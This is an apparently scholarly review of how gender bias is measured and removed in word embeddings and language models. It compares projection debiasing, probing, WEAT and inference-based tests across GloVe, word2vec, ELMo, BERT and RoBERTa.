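Hard-Debias takes its gender direction from the first principal component of ten word pairs. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) report in *It's All in the Name* that this component explained 60 percent of the variance in the original study and just over 40 percent in word2vec vectors they trained. With ten random vectors in 300 dimensions, each component would explain roughly a tenth of the variance, so the pairs clearly share a direction, but they also differ in ways that one direction can't capture.

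Bolukbasi and colleagues found a moderate rank correlation (0.51) between an occupation's position on the she–he axis and crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped it is. The occupations' positions in word2vec and GloVe had a correlation of 0.81, so the pattern isn't specific to one training method.

For the main test, the team searched the embedding for pairs of words x and y whose difference points in nearly the same direction as she − he. Ten crowd workers judged each of the 150 best pairs. At least half of the workers considered 29 pairs stereotyped, such as sewing–carpentry, and 72 appropriate, such as queen–king. Hard-Debias reduced the stereotyped share from 19 to 6 percent and left the number of appropriate pairs about the same. When the team asked for the word that relates to "she" as "doctor" relates to "he", the original vectors gave "nurse" and the debiased vectors gave "physician".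 Scores on two word-similarity benchmarks and an analogy benchmark changed by at most 0.4 points.

This test also depends on the removed direction, g. If "he" and "she" are one of the equalised pairs, she − he points along g after the edit, and the difference between any two neutral words has no component along g. The pair sewing–carpentry then scores zero and drops out of the list, even if "sewing" is still surrounded by other words associated with women.

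Bolukbasi and colleagues checked associative bias only by example. Before debiasing, the five occupations nearest the softball end of a softball–football axis included "receptionist", "waitress" and "registered nurse". After debiasing, those three dropped out and "infielder" and "major leaguer" moved up, though "bookkeeper" remained. The team called this promising but said they had no ground truth to quantify the effect against.

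### *Lipstick on a Pig*

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured associative bias in the Google News vectors before and after Hard-Debias. They removed all gender-specific words, which left a vocabulary of 26,189. They then ranked the remaining words by their original component along he − she and labelled the most extreme ones male or female. Because the labels come from the vectors before Hard-Debias, the tests measure how well the remaining dimensions predict the removed component.

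In the clustering test, the k-means algorithm divides the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two groups without access to the labels. In the classification test, a non-linear support vector machine learns from 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and predicts the labels of the other 4,000. A third test counts the male-labelled words among a word's nearest neighbours and correlates this count with the word's original bias. Gonen and Goldberg also tested GN-GloVe, a variant of GloVe trained to concentrate gender in the last coordinate, and compared it with ordinary GloVe vectors from the same text.

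| Test | word2vec, original | After Hard-Debias | GloVe, original | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation of bias with neighbours, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| The same, professions only | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

All the figures fall, but most fall only slightly. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg conclude that both methods mostly hide the bias. They consider hidden bias the more dangerous kind, because a program that screens résumés could use such words to learn to prefer men without seeing a pronoun.

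These results cover only the words with the strongest original bias and may partly reflect subject matter, so a clustering accuracy of 92.5 percent does not mean that 92.5 percent of the stereotyping survived. The most female words included "bra", "breastfeeding" and "petite", and the most male ones "rookie", "training_camp" and "journeyman". An algorithm could separate many of these by grouping the sports terms together. The concern remains, though, because a résumé filter that rewards sports vocabulary could still disadvantage women.

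### Why the groups stay together

The inner product of two word vectors w and u of length 1 splits into a part along the gender direction and a part from all other dimensions:

w·u = (w·g)(u·g) + w⊥·u⊥

Here w⊥ and u⊥ are what remains of the vectors after projection. The subtraction removes only the first term, which is usually tiny. If two occupations on the same side each have the average component of 0.08, their similarity falls by 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064.

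Even strongly gendered words stay close to each other after projection. Suppose two words have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and each has a component of 0.3 along g. Projection reduces their inner product to 0.41, and rescaling the vectors to length 1 raises it to 0.45. Gonen and Goldberg say that most word pairs keep their similarity almost by definition. For example, "nurse" and "receptionist" occur in many of the same contexts, and their vectors reflect those contexts in hundreds of dimensions.

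Projection can greatly change the similarity between two words if that similarity was already weak. Bolukbasi and colleagues calculated that the gender direction accounts for 67 percent of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball", two words with little else in common. That may be why their softball example looked encouraging.

Later measurements found less clustering after the same procedure. In *Double-Hard Debias*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) repeated the test with 500 male and 500 female words and obtained an accuracy of 62.1 percent on GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and 74.3 percent on word2vec, where 50 percent is chance. For GN-GloVe, however, they found 100 percent where Gonen and Goldberg had found 85.6. Wang and colleagues didn't rescale the vectors to length 1, which might explain some of the difference. K-means splits the data along its most prominent division,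 so a modest change to the vectors can produce a split unrelated to gender even though the gender information is still present. The classifier is the stronger test because it is trained specifically to identify gender.

Wang and colleagues suspect that word frequency distorts the gender direction. When they doubled the sentences containing "boy" in a training corpus and retrained GloVe, the length of the difference between the vectors for "boy" and "girl" changed by 5.8 percent, compared with 1.8 percent for "man" and "woman". Their method, Double-Hard Debias, first removes one of the embedding's dominant directions, which tend to encode frequency, and then applies Hard-Debias. Clustering accuracy fell further, to 55.5 percent on GloVe and 52.3 percent on word2vec. These scores are partly a result of selection, because the method tries several directions and removes the one that gives the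 lowest clustering accuracy on these same words.

Changing the training text affects associative bias differently from projection. Hall Maudslay and colleagues went through each document in a corpus and, with a probability of one half, swapped its gendered words and first names for counterparts of the other gender. They paired the 2,500 most common names of each gender by frequency and by how strongly each name indicates gender. After they trained word2vec on the altered text, the purity of the gender clusters fell by 49 percent on average. Of the methods they compared, those that swapped first names as well as gendered words reduced this clustering, whether they replaced the original text or added a swapped copy to it. The others, including Hard-Debias, did not. Swapping changes how often "nurse" and "receptionist" each occur with thousands of gendered words and names before the vectors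 are trained, whereas projection changes one component of the trained vectors. Swapping also requires training the embedding again.

### WEAT and the choice of gendered words

WEAT results after Hard-Debias range from almost no measured bias to statistically significant bias. In *On the Generalization of Projection-Based Gender Debiasing in Word Embedding*, Fersini, Candelieri and Pastore (2023) used pronouns as the gendered words. On GloVe, the effect size fell from 1.06 to −0.06 for science and arts, and from 0.41 to 0.01 for career and family. Gonen and Goldberg used first names, and all three standard gender tests remained statistically significant after Hard-Debias on word2vec.

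The equalise step probably explains much of this contrast. Once it has placed "he" and "she" symmetrically, every neutral word is equally similar to both, so a test built on equalised pairs necessarily gives zero. "Amy" and "John" aren't an equalised pair, and their vectors differ in many dimensions besides g. When Hall Maudslay and colleagues added 5,000 paired first names to the equalise step for vectors trained on Wikipedia, the effect size on the career and family test, which uses names, fell from 1.67 to 0.85.

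WEAT measures something close to direct bias when it uses equalised pronouns. When it uses names, it also detects associations that the projection left in place. Studies accordingly classify it differently. Hall Maudslay and colleagues list it under direct bias, while Kresin and colleagues list it under associative bias.

The effect of projection also depends on the training text. In the same study by Hall Maudslay and colleagues, projection with one component changed the effect size for arts and mathematics from 1.32 to −0.73 in vectors trained on news text, which reverses the stereotype, but only from 1.64 to 1.28 in vectors trained on Wikipedia.

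Ethayarajh and colleagues showed that the choice of words can reverse the result. When each of the four sets contains a single word, the effect size is always 2 or −2, however small the underlying difference. "Door" was significantly more male than "curtain" when the gendered words were "masculine" and "feminine", but significantly more female when they were "man" and "woman". They also proved that, even under ideal conditions, an unbiased word gets a score of zero only if the two gendered words are equally frequent in the training text. The standard lists are longer and better balanced, so real scores are less arbitrary, but a score near zero is informative only about the words in the lists.

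Fersini and colleagues also ran an analogy test that uses the embedding's geometry to select which of four word pairs best matches he–she. One pair is gendered by definition and is the correct choice, one is stereotyped, and two are unrelated to gender. On GloVe, Hard-Debias cut stereotyped choices from 11.5 to 7.9 percent, but correct choices also fell, from 83.5 to 80.9 percent, and unrelated ones rose from 5.0 to 11.1 percent. By this measure, Hard-Debias weakened gender information in general, including the definitional information it was supposed to preserve.

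### Removing more components

If removing one direction is not enough, one remedy is to remove several, as Kresin and colleagues did for GloVe, word2vec and fastText. The first component held just under half of the variance in the differences between paired words such as "he" and "she", and the first ten held more than 93 percent. These shares do not measure how much of the stereotyping in "nurse" or "engineer" the components hold.

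Removing only a later component had almost no effect on direct bias, largely because the later components are perpendicular to the first.

Removing any single component also made little difference to WEAT, which is consistent with its slow and uneven response to removing several. Kresin and colleagues don't list the word sets behind these scores, so it is hard to tell how much the choice of words affected them. The pattern fits the earlier algebra, in which most of the similarity between stereotyped words lies outside the gender direction.

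The damage to other information was more regular. The team measured it by calculating the fraction of each word's nearest neighbours that stayed the same after the edit. This fraction declined overall as more components were removed, and the average distance a vector moved grew steadily. No number of components was best for every embedding and every measure.

### Non-linear classifiers on GloVe

Under the theory of linear guardedness, a projection can prevent every linear classifier from detecting gender while a non-linear classifier still detects it. On GloVe, the gap between linear and non-linear classifiers is very large. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) labelled 21,996 words as male-biased, female-biased or neutral. They then trained small neural networks to distinguish the male-biased words from the female-biased ones after various edits to the vectors,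 a task where chance accuracy is 50 percent.

| Edit | Classifier accuracy | Word similarity | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| LEACE | 96.3% | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| FaRM | 52.7% | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| KRaM | 53.7% | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| LEOPARD, 200 dimensions kept | 65.2% | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| LEOPARD, 125 dimensions kept | 51.8% | 0.64 | 0.76 |

Word similarity is the rank correlation between the vectors' similarity scores and human ratings for 196 word pairs. Neighbour overlap is the fraction of a word's nearest neighbours that remain so after projection. A random arrangement would give 0.50, because the measure counts half of all the words as neighbours.

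LEACE preserved the vectors almost perfectly, but the classifier was still right 96.3 percent of the time. FaRM and KRaM, which transform the vectors with neural networks, brought the classifier close to chance but considerably worsened word similarity. LEOPARD, Saillenfest and Lemberger's own method, is a projection. It searches for a subspace in which the male, female and neutral words have the same distribution, not just the same mean. The version in the table applies a LEACE projection first.

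A projection can therefore protect GloVe vectors against the non-linear classifiers in this test, but it has to remove more than one direction. LEACE removed 2 of the 300 dimensions, one fewer than the number of groups. LEOPARD had to remove 175 to bring the classifier near chance, and with 100 removed the classifier still scored 65.2 percent.

The labels again come from the words' original positions along the gender direction, so the perfect score before the edit is unsurprising. The score after LEACE is more informative because it shows that the other dimensions are enough to recover which side nearly every word was originally on. As with the clustering results, the words' subject matter may explain some of this.

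*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* reported in October 2026 that its non-linear erasure method kept more information about professions in BERT's vectors than Obliviator did at the same level of gender leakage. Those experiments didn't include GloVe, so they don't show whether the method would also damage word similarity less in GloVe's vectors.

### From geometry to behaviour

Measurements of a static embedding table can show what information is available to a system built on it. If a classifier can recover a word's former gender association, an application could in principle learn to do the same. Whether a given application does so, and how much its decisions would change, has to be measured in the application itself. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) points out that WEAT was first used to show that word vectors contain associations known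 from psychology, and that researchers later used it to predict bias without much justification. The paper counted 34 conference papers from 2020 alone that used WEAT or SEAT.

Wang and colleagues compared several versions of GloVe by training the same coreference system, which works out which noun a pronoun refers to, on each one. They tested the resulting systems on WinoBias, a set of sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." Half the sentences match the gender stereotype of the profession and half contradict it. The gap is the difference in a system's score between the two halves. WinoBias also has two types of sentence.

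| GloVe version | Clustering accuracy | WEAT, career and family | Gap, type 1 | Gap, type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.0% | 1.81 | 29.0 | 15.2 |
| GN-GloVe | 100.0% | 1.82 | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Hard-Debias | 62.1% | 1.55 | 19.7 | 2.3 |
| Hard-Debias on all words | 62.1% | 1.55 | 10.4 | 3.6 |
| Double-Hard Debias | 55.5% | 1.53 | 7.7 | 0.9 |

GN-GloVe is as biased as the original when measured by clustering and WEAT, but it cut the type 1 gap by more than half, a larger reduction than Hard-Debias achieved. The two versions of Hard-Debias differ only in whether they also project words such as "mother". They treat neutral words the same way, so their geometric scores are identical, but their type 1 gaps are 19.7 and 10.4.

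Hard-Debias reduced this system's bias by about a third on type 1 sentences and by 85 percent on type 2 sentences, while the system's score on ordinary text fell by only 0.3 points. A single subtraction from a table of static vectors can therefore change behaviour substantially, even when much gender information remains in the vectors.

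## Layer-by-layer measurements of gender information

Researchers can measure a static embedding all at once, because it is a single table. To find out where RoBERTa encodes gender, they must measure each layer separately and account for differences between sentences.

### Gender from the word and from its sentence

The vector for "nurse" in a sentence can lean female because of the word itself or because of a nearby "she". Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, found both effects in ELMo. They swapped gendered words such as "he" and "she" in 400 sentences and compared the occupation words' vectors before and after the swap. Bolukbasi and colleagues had found one main component in static vectors, but principal component analysis of these differences gave two, so an edit that removes only one leaves the other in place. One component separated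 sentences about men from sentences about women, and the other separated words such as "lawyer" and "developer" from words such as "cashier" and "nurse".

Zhao and colleagues also trained a non-linear classifier to predict a person's gender from the vector of the occupation word alone. It was right for 95.1 percent of the men and 80.6 percent of the women, so the vector clearly contains information about the pronoun's gender. The difference in accuracy may come from the training text, which has 5.3 million male pronouns and 1.6 million female ones. But the test set had only 62 sentences and their swapped versions, so the difference amounts to about nine sentences.

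The same study tried to cancel the pronoun's effect by averaging each word's vectors from the original sentence and its gender-swapped version. In a coreference system tested on WinoBias, this cut the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences from 29.6 points to 11.1 at best. On easier sentences, where grammar also points to the answer, the gap fell from 7.1 to 1.1. The average still contains the occupation word's own gender association, which may explain much of the gap that remained on the harder sentences. Adding gender-swapped sentences to the system's training data instead reduced the gap on those sentences to 1.0.

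### Bias scores that disagree

Averaging over many sentences turns a contextual model back into a static table. Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, did this for each layer of several models, using 100,000 sentences. Most of what an individual sentence contributes averages out, so the resulting tables mainly reflect the words' own leanings. They then applied several bias measures designed for static embeddings, including these three:

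- Direct bias is the measure that Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced, here applied to professions.
- The difference of cosines compares a profession w with the average male vector m and the average female vector f. It is the average size of cos(w, m) − cos(w, f).
- Average similarity is the mean cosine between a profession and all the gendered words, male and female alike.

| Model | Direct bias | Difference of cosines | Average similarity |
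|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.050 | 0.075 | 0.240 |
| GloVe | 0.080 | 0.074 | 0.196 |
| BERT-base | 0.074 | 0.031 | 0.319 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.041 | 0.008 | 0.855 |

RoBERTa-base has the lowest score of the four on two measures and by far the highest on the third, average similarity. Ethayarajh found that vectors in other contextual models point in similar directions, and the same pattern in RoBERTa would explain these scores. Every profession would have a high cosine with every gendered word, and the differences between those cosines would be small. Average similarity doesn't compare male words with female ones, so a high value may have nothing to do with gender. RoBERTa's low scores on the other two measures are equally weak evidence that it is less biased than GloVe.

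The measures also show different patterns across layers. In BERT-base, the difference of cosines was roughly constant, while average similarity rose until the second-to-last layer. A fourth measure, based on the distance between vectors, was highest near the first and last layers. Which layer appears least biased therefore depends on the measure. BERT-base and BERT-large also had very different patterns, although Google trained them on the same text, so the training data alone do not determine where the bias appears.

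Another problem with direct bias is that it relies on the first principal component, which explained less than 35 percent of the variance in most of these tables, compared with 60 percent in the original study of word2vec. Bommasani and colleagues argue that properly judging a debiasing method requires a reliable measure of bias before and after it is applied.

### Description-length probing

All the cosine measures depend on a choice of gendered words. A probe avoids this choice. It is a classifier trained to predict a property from a model's vectors, and it learns from labelled examples which features predict gender. But its accuracy can be misleading. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) trained a probe to identify parts of speech from ELMo's input vectors, and it reached 93.7 percent accuracy. On a control task, in which they gave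 each word in the vocabulary a random tag, it reached 96.3 percent. The random tags had no relation to the vectors, so the probe had memorised them.

Voita and Titov's alternative also measures how much effort the probe needs. Suppose Alice has the vectors of many biographies and the gender of each person, while Bob has only the vectors. Alice wants to send Bob the genders in as few bits as possible. Without using the vectors, she needs one bit per person. If they share a probe that gives the correct gender a probability p, she needs −log₂ p bits for that person. This is 0.15 bits for p = 0.9, 1 bit for p = 0.5 and 3.3 bits for p = 0.1, so a confident mistake takes more bits than not using the vectors at all.

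Bob doesn't have a trained probe, and sending him one would also cost bits. A procedure called the online code solves this problem:

1. Alice sends the labels of a small first block at one bit each.
2. Alice and Bob each train a probe on that block, with the same starting values and training procedure, so they get identical probes.
3. Alice uses the probe to encode the next block, which Bob decodes with his copy.
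4. Both retrain on all the labels sent so far, and they repeat the process until the last block.

Voita and Titov send 0.1 percent of the data first and then roughly double the total at each step. The length of the whole message is

L_online = n₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(labels of the next block | its vectors)

where n₁ is the size of the first block, K is the number of classes, and the sum covers all later blocks, each encoded with the latest probe. The compression score compares this with the cost of sending all n labels without a probe:

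compression = L_uniform / L_online, with L_uniform = n log₂ K

Suppose there are 1,000 people. The first 100 labels take 100 bits, the next 100 take 50, the next 300 take 60, and the last 500 take 40. The total is 250 bits, so the compression is 4. If gender is harder to find in the vectors, the same blocks might take 100, 90, 180 and 40 bits. The final probe is just as good, but the total is 410 bits and the compression is only 2.4. A score of 1 means that the vectors didn't help, and a score of C means that each label took 1/C bits on average. In the ELMo experiment, the random tags took 302,000 bits and the real parts of speech took 173,000, although the probe was more accurate on the random tags.

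Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) applied this method to gender in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, but their printed formula inverts the ratio, dividing online code length by uniform code length. They can't have used that formula for their results. They report scores of 12 to 24 and treat higher scores as a sign that gender is easier to read, but under the printed formula a score of 23 would mean that the probe needed 23 bits for a label that takes one bit to send directly. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021), which their study follows, defines compression as uniform over online code length. Voita and Titov's numbers also fit that definition. In one of their tasks, 207,830 yes-or-no labels took about 51,000 bits, and the score was 4.0. The printed ratio is almost certainly an error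 that doesn't affect the findings.

### Gender across the layers of BERT and RoBERTa

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar used Bias in Bios, a collection of 396,347 online biographies labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 occupations. They probed every layer of BERT-base, BERT-large, RoBERTa-base and JINA Embeddings, a newer model for document search. As a baseline, they probed models with the same architectures and random weights.

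Gender was easy to read from the first layer of BERT-large but not from the first layer of BERT-base. In all four models, it then became harder to read through the early and middle layers, until each trained model scored clearly below its random baseline. The score rose again near the end and was highest at the last layer.

A model with random weights can score well because its vectors for "he" and "she" still differ, and its attention layers still mix them into the vectors of other words. This baseline therefore shows how well gender can be read from a model's vectors before the model has learned anything.

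Zakizadeh and Pilehvar suggest that early layers abstract away from gender and later ones reintroduce it. However, low probe scores in the middle layers do not mean that the information is gone. Each layer computes its vectors only from those of the previous layer, so all the vectors of a text taken together cannot gain information about gender from one layer to the next. If a probe can read gender at the last layer, the middle layers must also contain it, either in a form that is harder for the probe to learn or in vectors that the probe did not receive. A developer who debiases a middle layer because probes find little gender there could therefore miss information that later layers make easy to read.

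At the last layer, BERT-base scored 23.47 and BERT-large 23.08. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar plot RoBERTa-base on a scale that ends at about 10. Encoding a gender label takes about 0.04 bits with BERT's vectors and 0.1 bits with RoBERTa's. A probe would match these figures by always giving the correct gender a probability of 97 percent with BERT and 93 percent with RoBERTa. Gender is therefore somewhat harder to read from RoBERTa's vectors than from BERT's, but still easy.

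RoBERTa's lower scores are more likely to come from its training than from its architecture, which it shares with BERT. RoBERTa was trained for longer and without next-sentence prediction, a task that BERT learns alongside word prediction. The study nevertheless attributes the lower scores to architecture. At the last layer, BERT-base scores slightly higher than BERT-large, although the study concludes that larger models store more gender information.

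Biographies contain many pronouns, so a probe can identify the gender of someone whose biography begins "She graduated from" without using any stereotype about her occupation. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar nevertheless define a layer as biased if its score exceeds the random baseline by more than a threshold. Their scores are better understood as measuring gender information of every kind, only part of which is stereotype.

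### RoBERTa before and after fine-tuning

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) provide an earlier, independent check on RoBERTa in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*. They used the same collection, but probed the model on equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, so a probe couldn't infer gender from the occupation alone. For each biography, they probed only the vector of a marker at the start of the text, which classifiers commonly use as a summary. They measured RoBERTa before and after fine-tuning (further training) to predict occupations.

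| RoBERTa's weights | Compression | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.61 | 0.18 |
| Pretrained | 10.12 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned on the original biographies | 4.12 | 0.24 |
| Fine-tuned, with biographies repeated to balance gender | 8.52 | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned, with biographies dropped to balance gender | 3.57 | 0.28 |
| Fine-tuned on text without names and gendered words | 1.70 | 0.59 |

The pretrained score agrees well with the later study. Fine-tuning more than halved it, and removing names and gendered words from the fine-tuning text reduced it much further. This fits the idea that pronouns, names and titles account for much of the gender information that can be read from the model. Both ways of balancing the data gave each occupation equal numbers of women and men, but they had very different effects. Repeating biographies made gender twice as readable as it was after ordinary fine-tuning,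 while dropping some biographies produced no statistically significant change.

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar found the same effect of fine-tuning in BERT-base, BERT-large and RoBERTa-base. After five passes through the training data, gender was much harder to read from the vectors, especially in the last layers, where it had been easiest to read. Scores often fell below those of random models fine-tuned on the same task. They suggest that much of a fine-tuned model's bias may therefore be in the classifier on top rather than in the vectors below it. The scores alone can't establish this. Encoding a gender label still takes only 0.24 bits with the fine-tuned RoBERTa in the table, so the vectors contain plenty of gender information for a classifier to use.

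### How debiasing methods change the scores

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar also tested four debiasing methods. Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) trains a model on text in which gendered words have counterparts of the other gender. The dropout method switches off more of the network at random during training, which is meant to reduce the accidental associations the model learns. ADELE trains small added modules on CDA text and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar call the fourth method "orthogonal projection" and describe it as a linear projection, but the method they cite, by Kaneko and Bollegala, fine-tunes the model to make its vectors perpendicular to gender directions. The results therefore do not show the effect of subtracting a direction from a finished model's vectors.

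The timing of CDA made a large difference. In BERT-large, using it from the start of training cut the last-layer score from 23.08 to 11.98, while adding it to the finished model cut the score only to 20.34. Using dropout from the start lowered the score less, and adding it later raised BERT-base's score from 23.47 to 24.63.

Even after the largest reduction, a probe can predict gender easily. A score of 11.98 corresponds to 0.08 bits per label, which is equivalent to always giving the correct gender a probability of 94 percent, compared with 97 percent before debiasing. Gender can remain predictable even if debiasing works. CDA makes "nurse" appear about as often with "he" as with "she", but the pronouns stay in the text, and a model trained on it still has to represent them. A probe on biographies can't show how much of the reduction came from weaker stereotypes.

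The plotted scores for RoBERTa-base reach about 10 in the original model but almost 20 in the debiased versions, so at least one of the four debiasing methods seems to have made gender much easier to read from the model. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during the original training. Their evidence for this comes from BERT-large, the only model for which they compare early and late versions of the same method.

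### Stereotypes by layer

A technique called the logit lens measures what a model would predict at each layer, rather than what a probe can find there. It applies the model's final output matrix to the vectors of an earlier layer, as if the model ended at that point. *Layered Bias* (Prakash and Lee, 2023) used it on OPT, LLaMA and LLaMA-2, three models with about 7 billion parameters each that predict the next word from the preceding text. The paper calculated how often each layer gave a stereotypical sentence a higher probability than an anti-stereotypical one.

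This preference generally grew from the first layer to the later ones, though on one test set it rose and fell several times. After further training on text with swapped demographic words, the curves had much the same shape and were often slightly lower. Because this measure compares stereotypes directly, it doesn't count a correct reading of "she" as bias. It is less reliable in early layers, since the output matrix was designed for the last layer. Prakash and Lee found that some layers just predicted a common continuation, such as "light" after "day". A weak stereotype in the first layers could therefore just mean that their vectors don't yet correspond to sensible predictions.

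### Whether one direction holds across words and contexts

Projection assumes that a direction estimated from some words and sentences also captures gender in others. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (Xiao and Li, 2026) tested this assumption for grammatical gender, which makes the Spanish word for moon feminine and the word for sun masculine. Xiao and Li collected about 6,000 nouns for objects in each of Spanish and French. They took the vectors from the last layer of BERT-type models, including CamemBERT and XLM-R, which are both related to RoBERTa.

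Xiao and Li estimated the grammatical gender direction from four fifths of the nouns, projected it out, and measured how much the gap between masculine and feminine nouns shrank among the remaining fifth. They also measured how much of the gap between pairs such as "actor" and "actriz" survived, since the edit was supposed to remove grammatical gender but keep the gender of people. The paper includes a version of these measures along the removed direction, but it would always equal zero after projection, so the reported scores must use a different direction.

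Projecting out the difference of group means removed 93 percent of the gap among new nouns and kept 82 percent of the gap between the occupation pairs. A support vector machine's direction removed 77 percent and kept 80 percent. Linear discriminant analysis, which also accounts for the spread within each group, removed only 44 percent and kept 87 percent. The success of group means is partly guaranteed, because this projection always closes the average gap in the fitting sample. The result on new nouns is more informative because it shows that the direction also works for words that were not used to define it.

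The team also compared simple template sentences with sentences from Wikipedia. Templates gave the cleaner direction in all six combinations of language and model, but the share of the gap removed differed by less than 2 percentage points. Wikipedia sentences scored higher on the combined measure of both goals in three of the six combinations, although the paper claims that templates are best throughout. The results are encouraging for a single direction, but they concern a grammatical property that every noun has. A stereotype about nurses has no such fixed marker, and its strength can depend on the rest of the sentence.

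Recent language models show this dependence. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) gave nine models short texts such as "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" and asked for the person's likely gender. The models included Gemini 2.5 Flash and versions of LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral. Walking past a shop is almost no evidence of a person's gender. Yet when the text mentioned something stereotypically associated with women, 34.8 percent of answers were "female", compared with 14.2 percent for neutral control sentences.

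Across all 124 female and male concepts, merely mentioning a concept had 73 percent of the effect of connecting it to the person, as in "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store". In the four models whose next-word probabilities the team measured, the mention also nearly doubled the odds of a word of the stereotypical gender relative to the other, and the shift went in the stereotypical direction for 119 of the 124 concepts. Mentioning gender-neutral concepts such as a coffee shop also moved the models slightly towards female words, so a small part of the rise in "female" answers may not come from stereotypes.

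Chen and colleagues' result illustrates why editing one word is not enough, although they did not examine the models' internal vectors. "Someone" has no particular gender association of its own. The association comes from "cosmetics store", which a projection applied only to the input vector of "someone" would not change.

### Readable information and used information

A high probe score shows that gender is easy to extract, not that the model uses it. For example, gender is easier to extract from the random-weight RoBERTa baseline (5.61) than from a RoBERTa fine-tuned to predict occupations (4.12), although the baseline can't have learned a stereotype.

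A bias can become easier to read from a model even as the model relies on it less, as Mendelson and Belinkov found for a different kind of bias. BERT models that classify whether one sentence follows from another often rely on a shortcut, predicting that it does if both contain the same words. One of the training methods they tested to discourage this raised accuracy from 38.9 to 74.0 percent on sentences where the shortcut fails. But the compression score for word overlap also rose, from 3.2 to 4.9, which means the overlap had become easier to read from the model. One possible reason is that a model has to detect a misleading clue before it can discount it.

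Choosing which layer to edit requires evidence that changing the layer changes the model's behaviour. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) argues that debiasing a model's internal vectors is worthwhile only if those vectors influence its behaviour. In an LSTM, an older type of language model that reads a text word by word, the study found that gender was concentrated in the input vectors and that changing the bias there also changed the bias in a later task.

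## Experiments applying the same projections to static and contextual models

Researchers have applied the same projection to static and contextual models and given the edited models the same task to test whether removing gender information changes their decisions. The results contradict the claim that projection works only on static embeddings, but they depend heavily on when the projection happens.

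### The gender-occupation inference test

In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) implies a second sentence (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. These answers are called entailment, contradiction and neutral. *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings* (Dev, Li and colleagues, 2019) turned this task into a test of gender bias. The premise "The doctor bought a bagel" doesn't indicate the doctor's gender, so the correct answer is neutral for both the hypothesis "The woman bought a bagel" and the hypothesis "The man bought a bagel".

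A model built on GloVe often gets such pairs wrong. Given "The driver owns a cabinet", it assigned a 50 percent probability of entailment to "The man owns a cabinet". For "The woman owns a cabinet", it assigned 4 percent to entailment and 65 percent to contradiction.

Dev and colleagues generated roughly two million pairs from a template, using 164 occupations, 27 verbs, 184 objects and six gendered nouns (man, woman, guy, girl, gentleman and lady). Neutral is meant to be the correct answer for every pair, and bias is the shortfall from that ideal. They measure it in three ways:

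- Net neutral is the average probability of the neutral answer.
- Fraction neutral is the share of pairs for which neutral is the most probable answer.
- The threshold score is the share of pairs for which the probability of neutral reaches a set level, such as 0.7.

Suppose a model gives the neutral label probabilities of 0.8, 0.45 and 0.2 on three pairs, and neutral is the most probable label on the second pair. Net neutral is then 0.48, fraction neutral is two thirds, and the threshold score at 0.7 is one third.

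All the models learned the task from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a large collection of labelled sentence pairs. For GloVe and ELMo, Dev and colleagues trained a separate classifier on top of the word vectors, whereas they fine-tuned all of BERT-base.

### Projection in GloVe and ELMo

For GloVe, Dev and colleagues used he − she as the gender direction and projected it out of every word vector, without exception. They then trained the classifier on the edited embeddings. The average neutral probability rose from 38.7 to 48.0 percent, and accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs did not fall. Removing random directions instead slightly lowered the neutral probability, so the gain did not come merely from losing a dimension.

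| Model and edit | Net neutral | Net neutral with random directions | Neutral probability of at least 0.7 | SNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, unedited | 38.7 | – | 11.4 | 87.0 |
| GloVe, projected | 48.0 | 36.2 | 29.7 | 87.2 |
| ELMo, unedited | 41.7 | – | 6.3 | 88.4 |
| ELMo, all three layers projected | 42.3 | 42.8 | 7.9 | 87.4 |
| ELMo, first layer projected | 48.8 | 41.4 | 36.4 | 88.0 |
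| BERT, unedited | 42.1 | – | 20.9 | 90.2 |
| BERT, projected at test time only | 39.6 | 39.8 | 16.7 | – |
| BERT, projected in fine-tuning and at test time | 51.6 | 33.8 | 35.4 | 90.2 |

ELMo produces three vectors for each word. The first depends only on the word's spelling, so it is the same in every sentence, like a static embedding. The other two also depend on the rest of the sentence. The classifier receives a weighted mix of all three.

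Dev and colleagues first let ELMo compute all three vectors and then projected a gender direction out of each. They estimated these directions from word vectors averaged over a million sentences. This worked no better than projecting out random directions. They then projected he − she out of the first layer only, before ELMo computed the other two, and net neutral rose to 48.8 percent, slightly above the result for GloVe.

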